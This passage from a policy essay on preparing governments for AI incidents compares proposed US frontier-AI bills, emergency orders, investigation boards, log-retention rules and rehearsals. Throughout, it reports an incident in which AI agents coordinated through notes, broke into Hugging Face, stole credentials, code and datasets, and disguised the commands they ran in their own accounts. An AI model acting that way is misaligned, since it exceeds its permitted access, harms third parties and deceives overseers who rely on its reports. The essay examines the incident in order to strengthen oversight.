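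They chose three famous disasters and acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Warnings that people heed in time rarely become famous, so this literature probably makes institutions look worse than they are. It still describes fairly well how OpenAI's staff came to let the hacking test continue in June.

A warning can also lead to the wrong rule. After the laboratory accidents of 2014, the government restricted an unrelated kind of virus research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes a larger failure. The atomic bomb was about as clear a warning as governments have ever received, and between 1944 and 1951 serious people proposed putting the technology under international control. The United States took such a plan to the United Nations, but the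 Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

Warnings seem more likely to make a response possible than to ensure it is a good one. Near misses have led to sensible rules where a regulator already had suitable powers and understood the fault, as with Waymo. When either was missing, officials often waited for a worse accident or adopted whatever proposal was ready. More capable AI agents may also become better at hiding what they have done, in which case a year without another known incident would be weak evidence that a repair had worked.

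### Telling overreaction from paralysis while events are under way

Officials have to judge a measure within weeks, before historians can compare the costs. They can start by working out what they would have to believe for the measure to be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs developers and customers $500 million a month, and that the feared incident would do $20 billion of damage.

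break-even reduction in risk = $0.5 billion / $20 billion = 2.5 percentage points a month

Officials who impose the pause should be willing to say that each month of it makes the incident at least 2.5 percentage points less likely. That may be reasonable for a month or two, while a known flaw remains unfixed. A year's pause would have to make the incident 30 points less likely, which is hard to believe unless it was already fairly likely. If the feared damage were $2 trillion, a year's pause would need to reduce the probability by only 0.3 points. People who disagree about a pause often disagree about how much damage the worst case would do, so it helps to have them state their estimates.

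Officials should also ask what people will use instead of a restricted model. If customers are moving to models with weaker safeguards, the restriction may be adding to the danger, as Germany's nuclear phase-out did when coal replaced some of the lost power. The regulator could check this every week from cloud companies' records, although these would not cover private copies of open-weight models.

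Paralysis is easiest to recognise when a regulator forecasts a serious risk and still does nothing binding, as the FAA did in December 2018. Soon after an incident, an agency should therefore write down how likely it thinks a repeat is over the next three months. If it can't defend leaving the models alone given that risk, it should act before the investigation is complete.

Another sign of paralysis is officials asking critics to prove that a licensed system will fail again. This shifts the burden of proof away from the developer, as the shuttle's managers shifted it away from those who wanted to launch. The reverse can happen in a long pause, when a company has repaired the known fault and passed the agreed test, but officials ask it to prove that nothing else could ever go wrong. No developer can prove that, so the pause has become a ban, and officials should have to justify it as a ban.

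## Preparing institutions before an incident

An agency that waits until after an accident to look for legal powers, investigators and evidence will not have them in the weeks when it needs them most. Legal powers have to come first, because without them officials can do little with even excellent findings. After that, a government needs, in rough order of priority, an independent investigator with good records to work from, trained staff, draft rules, rehearsals, and a plan for customers who lose access to a model.

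### A power to issue emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless there is no time. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

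Every order must state the conditions that would end it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day for each violation. Under this procedure, the officials who took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June would have had to write down their reasons and defend them.

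The power has a high threshold, though. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. On 20 July, when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done at Hugging Face, an honest official would have struggled to conclude that the theft of code and datasets posed such a risk. A law therefore also needs a smaller power for near misses. For example, if officials had reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had lost control of an agent, they could issue a 14-day order to stop one test and preserve its records.

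The July text also uses California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, which may exclude some of the most capable models on sale. It lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

An order is also useless if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Developers of open-weight models could not comply once people had downloaded the models. The bill gives the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department instead of Commerce (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress should choose one department, since two could issue conflicting orders.

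### Four proposals for a federal law

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. They are the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

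In the table, "July" marks details from the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors first introduced it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what proof | How soon | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger before release. Serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | Emergency orders almost at once. Most other measures after 18 months | Emergency orders could stop them |
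| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The new Commerce regulator | The developer needs approval before release | Before each release | Approval at release would not by itself reach them |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Commerce secretary (July) | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for 45 days (July) | At once in an emergency. Rules for verifiers within 180 days (July) | Emergency orders cover them (July) |
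| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and register with Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing, then a court has to rule | A court could block their use |

Only MONITOR is strictly a licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would have government staff test models before a company used them, even internally. SAFE would also let CAISI require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge of research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

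SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. By then, frontier models would have gained about 21 points on Epoch AI's index, even at the older rate of 14 a year. A new agency needs time to hire people and write rules, but for those 18 months the secretary could halt a model without having the evaluators whose evidence should inform the decision, which is close to what happened in June. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring record-keeping and access for CAISI's testers from the day the law is signed.

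The bills also differ on private testing. FAI, the think tank that called Trump's June order involuntary preapproval, expects licensed verifiers to compete on speed, price and quality, and the threat of losing their licence to deter shoddy work. It also wants strong testing capacity at CAISI. Anthropic's draft doesn't license auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft lets developers pay the auditors as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

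The July FRONTIER text would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. The text would also make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in California's law that let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported.

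But the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Such standards were the main demand in a September letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and other organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the July version for dropping an earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger through the bill's confidential channel.

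None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. SAFE's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

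Sponsors may have to reintroduce all three bills, because any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. In August, one congressman wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and get it through committee in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill didn't get through. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

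### What the Constitution and the courts require

An American licensing regime needs a clear statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held that an agency claiming power over a question of vast economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Licensing the products of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would almost certainly raise such a question. A regulator that stretched an older law to cover AI might lose its power in court during an emergency.

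Developers could also argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint, an official ban on speech in advance. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made this argument in the 1990s against rules that required a licence to export encryption software. An appeals court agreed with him in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court ruled again. In a 2001 case about unlocking DVDs, another appeals court accepted that software can be speech but let the government restrict what the software does.

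Nobody knows yet whether the Supreme Court would treat an AI model as speech. Someone who publishes open weights or research code probably has a better claim to free speech protection than a company whose agent breaks into networks. A rule against explaining certain facts about viruses would be harder to defend than a rule against unauthorised access, because it restricts what the model tells people. If the courts did treat models as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, would matter a great deal, because it requires a licensing authority to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wants to keep a work from the public. A law like MONITOR would be legally safer with a firm deadline for each decision.

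Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before it loses a licence, but officials can act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, partly because mine owners could ask for relief and get an answer within five days. In 1979 it had sided with a racehorse trainer because he might have served his whole suspension before anyone heard his appeal. An AI law should also guarantee a hearing within days, because a developer could lose most of a product's lead over its rivals during a 45-day order.

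### A one-off commission or a permanent board

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission within two weeks of Three Mile Island, but governments are often slower. Congress took fourteen months to create a commission on the September 11 attacks. President Obama set up an inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster within weeks, but the Senate blocked a bill that would have let it summon witnesses. A temporary commission can attract famous members and a lot of public attention, but it has to hire its staff during the crisis, and it closes before anyone can check whether agencies followed its advice.

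The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated transport accidents since 1967 and has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. It has about 400 staff and can send a team to a crash site within hours. It usually publishes basic facts within a month and full findings in one to two years. The board makes no rules and punishes no one for a crash. It names a probable cause and recommends changes, and the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply. Its independence matters because a regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as the Federal Aviation Administration's did to the 737 MAX crashes.

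The NTSB needs manufacturers' expertise, so it lets them join investigations on terms the board sets. When Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about the Alaska Airlines panel blowout in 2024, the board cut off the company's access to the investigation's records. By contrast, OpenAI set the limits on METR's inquiry at the company.

A permanent board can still fail to get its recommendations adopted promptly. The NTSB first recommended automatic braking to prevent train collisions after a crash in 1969. Congress did not require it until 2008, after 25 people had died in a collision in California, and railways finished installing it in 2020. The board's independence also depends on the president respecting it, and President Trump removed one of its members in 2025.

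The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest American precedent for AI, did worse. President Biden's administration set it up in 2022 to study major hacks. In 2024 it published a damning report on Microsoft's security, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. An executive order had created the board, so no law protected it when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. They were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies at the time.

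METR called for something more systematic soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wanted companies to log every incident in which agents violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. They would need to:

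- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

Investigators might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether that part caused the behaviour. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggested quicker, narrower inquiries to establish basic facts. Its own inquiry at OpenAI fell short of this list, especially on training. A company could grant everything on the list voluntarily, but only a law can force a company with something to hide to do so.

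Toh (2026) called on the government to examine systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation, in the Brennan Center for Justice paper *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. The paper was published on 29 September, the day before the Senate's hearing. Congress could start at once because it can summon witnesses, but a committee has few people who can read an agent's logs.

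A permanent AI board seems the better choice, and there appear to be enough incidents to occupy it between disasters. METR had documented 44 across the leading developers by May 2026, and California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. A small board could investigate the worst few each year and look for common causes in the rest. After a catastrophe, a president could still appoint a commission to consider wider questions, such as whether the country should license AI at all.

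### The records companies would have to keep

The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines plane whose panel blew out kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, and Congress required them a few months after the accident.

AI investigators could lose evidence in the same way. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on 12 May, and OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, 69 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing from before 20 June. Six months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of agents in training and testing, with a ban on deleting anything relevant once an incident comes to light.

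The law should cover at least these records:

- each command that the computer actually ran, stored where agents cannot change it
- the agent's instructions, outputs and written reasoning
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards in force
- the tools, accounts and passwords available to the agent
- traffic in and out of the test environment
- every alert, with the name of the person who dealt with it and the reason for the decision

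The last item would have let an outsider examine why OpenAI's staff allowed the run to continue on 27 June. Keeping the agents' account of their actions separate from the computer's record would have exposed the commands the agents disguised.

Companies could do much of this now. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models while they run, and found that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. This finding applies only when the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't very skilled attackers. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed on five.

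Logs of customers' conversations are harder to handle because they may contain medical or business secrets. A regulator could require that these logs be stored for less time and let investigators open them only for a named incident.

### People who can start work the same day

Secure access to a developer's models takes longer to arrange than an emergency allows. Background checks can take months, and a developer will reasonably refuse to hand its weights to an official with an ordinary laptop. Before any incident, the regulator should clear its staff, agree confidentiality terms with each developer, and equip a room at each developer's offices where the staff can run the models without removing anything.

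Inspectors stationed permanently inside the companies would be quicker still. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. But an inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to see problems as they do, a drawback nuclear regulators know from long experience. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. Two years might be a long enough posting at an AI company, where an inspector could also be hoping for a job offer.

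Some institution also has to watch for slow changes that no single alert would reveal. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides promotes, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

### Draft rules and promises made in advance

A regulator can write most of an emergency rule before it knows which company will need it. An order against agents that escape from a test environment could set out the duties and the exit condition in advance, with blanks for the developer, the model and the date. Officials could publish the draft and take comments before an incident occurs. Capitol Releases reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors spent seven weeks reworking an earlier draft in response to feedback, and no agency will have that long after a power cut. However, officials may use the rule they have instead of the one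 they need, as they did with pathogen research in 2014. They should therefore specify in each draft what evidence would make it the wrong response.

Some decisions can be made entirely in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent, so nobody has to argue during a crash about whether to stop. In AI, people call such rules if-then commitments: if a model shows a given capability, the developer applies a given safeguard or stops. A capability is much harder to measure than a share price, so an AI commitment also has to name the test and the person who judges the result.

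Anthropic was able to drop a safety commitment because it had set the commitment itself. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it added security and filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The commitment worked as intended in this case, and keeping it was only a modest burden. Anthropic had also promised to halt if its safeguards fell behind, which could have lost the company its place at the frontier. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

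Anthropic's reasoning is respectable, and the company has since paused some training anyway. But it could have made the same argument in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company acting alone has the most reason to abandon it. Legislators could make the promise legally binding on all developers, or at least require a company to give six months' notice before weakening its own.

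### Rehearsals

American nuclear plants must rehearse an accident with state and local authorities every two years. AI has no exercises as regular as these, though several organisations have run some and published what they learned.

The federal cybersecurity agency CISA held an exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a second that September. It turned the lessons into a voluntary guide to sharing information. In an exercise that the research organisation RAND described in 2025, participants played senior American officials facing attacks on infrastructure, without knowing whether a foreign state or AI agents acting alone were responsible. RAND concluded that the government needed faster technical analysis and ready-made channels to developers and foreign leaders. The organisers of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a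 role-playing game about AI development, found that races between players repeatedly made the situation less stable.

Players who know they are in a game may take risks that officials wouldn't take in a real incident, so these exercises are better at exposing practical gaps, such as missing phone numbers, than at predicting decisions. They also help only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Its draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Covid-19 arrived within months, and the US response had both problems.

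A regulator could learn more from small, unannounced drills. It might ask a developer to list every copy of a model's weights by the end of the day, since OpenAI overlooked a copy for several days in July. Or it might ask the company to cut a test agent's internet access and time how long this takes.

### Customers of a withdrawn model

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing a widely used AI model could have similar effects, and officials who have not planned for this disruption may leave a dangerous model running.

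The European Union has required banks since January 2025 to have a way of leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A similar rule for AI could make hospitals, banks and power companies keep a second model ready and switch to it for one day a year. But rivals may not have the computers to absorb everyone at once. If one of three equally popular models disappeared, the other two would each have to handle half as much work again:

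(1/3) / (2/3) = 50 per cent more

The developer's previous model is often the most practical substitute, because it can run on the computers freed by the withdrawal. If both models share the fault, the order could instead let hospitals keep using the current model for a few extra days, with close monitoring and no internet access for the agents.

### A checklist

| Preparation | Error it prevents | How to tell whether it's ready |
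|---|---|---|
| Emergency power with a time limit | Using an unrelated law, or doing nothing | A lawyer can name the section, the standard of proof and the court |
| Smaller orders for near misses | Choosing between withdrawal and no action | Officials can stop one test without touching customers |
| Permanent investigator | Letting the company or the regulator judge itself | It can demand evidence and has its own budget |
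| Protected logs | Losing the evidence, or believing an agent's false account | Investigators can reconstruct a randomly chosen run from five months ago |
| Cleared staff with secure access | Acting on one unverified report | A second team can repeat a test within two days |
| Draft rules | Adopting whatever proposal happens to be lying around | The public has commented on them |
| Binding if-then commitments | Moving the threshold once a model crosses it | The developer can't change the test alone |
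| Rehearsals | Finding out too late that nobody is in charge | Somebody has fixed the faults from the last one |
| Fallback plans | Keeping a dangerous model because customers need it | Critical customers have switched models for a day |

### The danger of political abuse

A president could use a standing emergency power to punish a developer that criticised the government, or to help a rival whose owner donated to a campaign. Emergencies also tend to last. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than forty years later because each president renewed it. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft bill as the company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it.

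Anthropic's proposal would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model. The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission is hard to justify. But going to court is a better idea than its critics allow, because federal judges can issue a temporary order within hours.

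The July FRONTIER Act relies on expiry dates, fresh findings, a hearing at which the secretary bears the burden of proof, and copies of every order sent to Congress. It would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as foreign access, so it should be required for every order based on a model's safety or security.

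A combination would probably work best. The secretary could issue an order alone, but it would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. The application for an extension would have to explain why comparable models from other companies did not need the same treatment, which would make it harder to single out an enemy. None of this would stop a president willing to ignore the courts. But leaving the power out of the law did not protect Anthropic in June, when officials found another statute with weaker court review.
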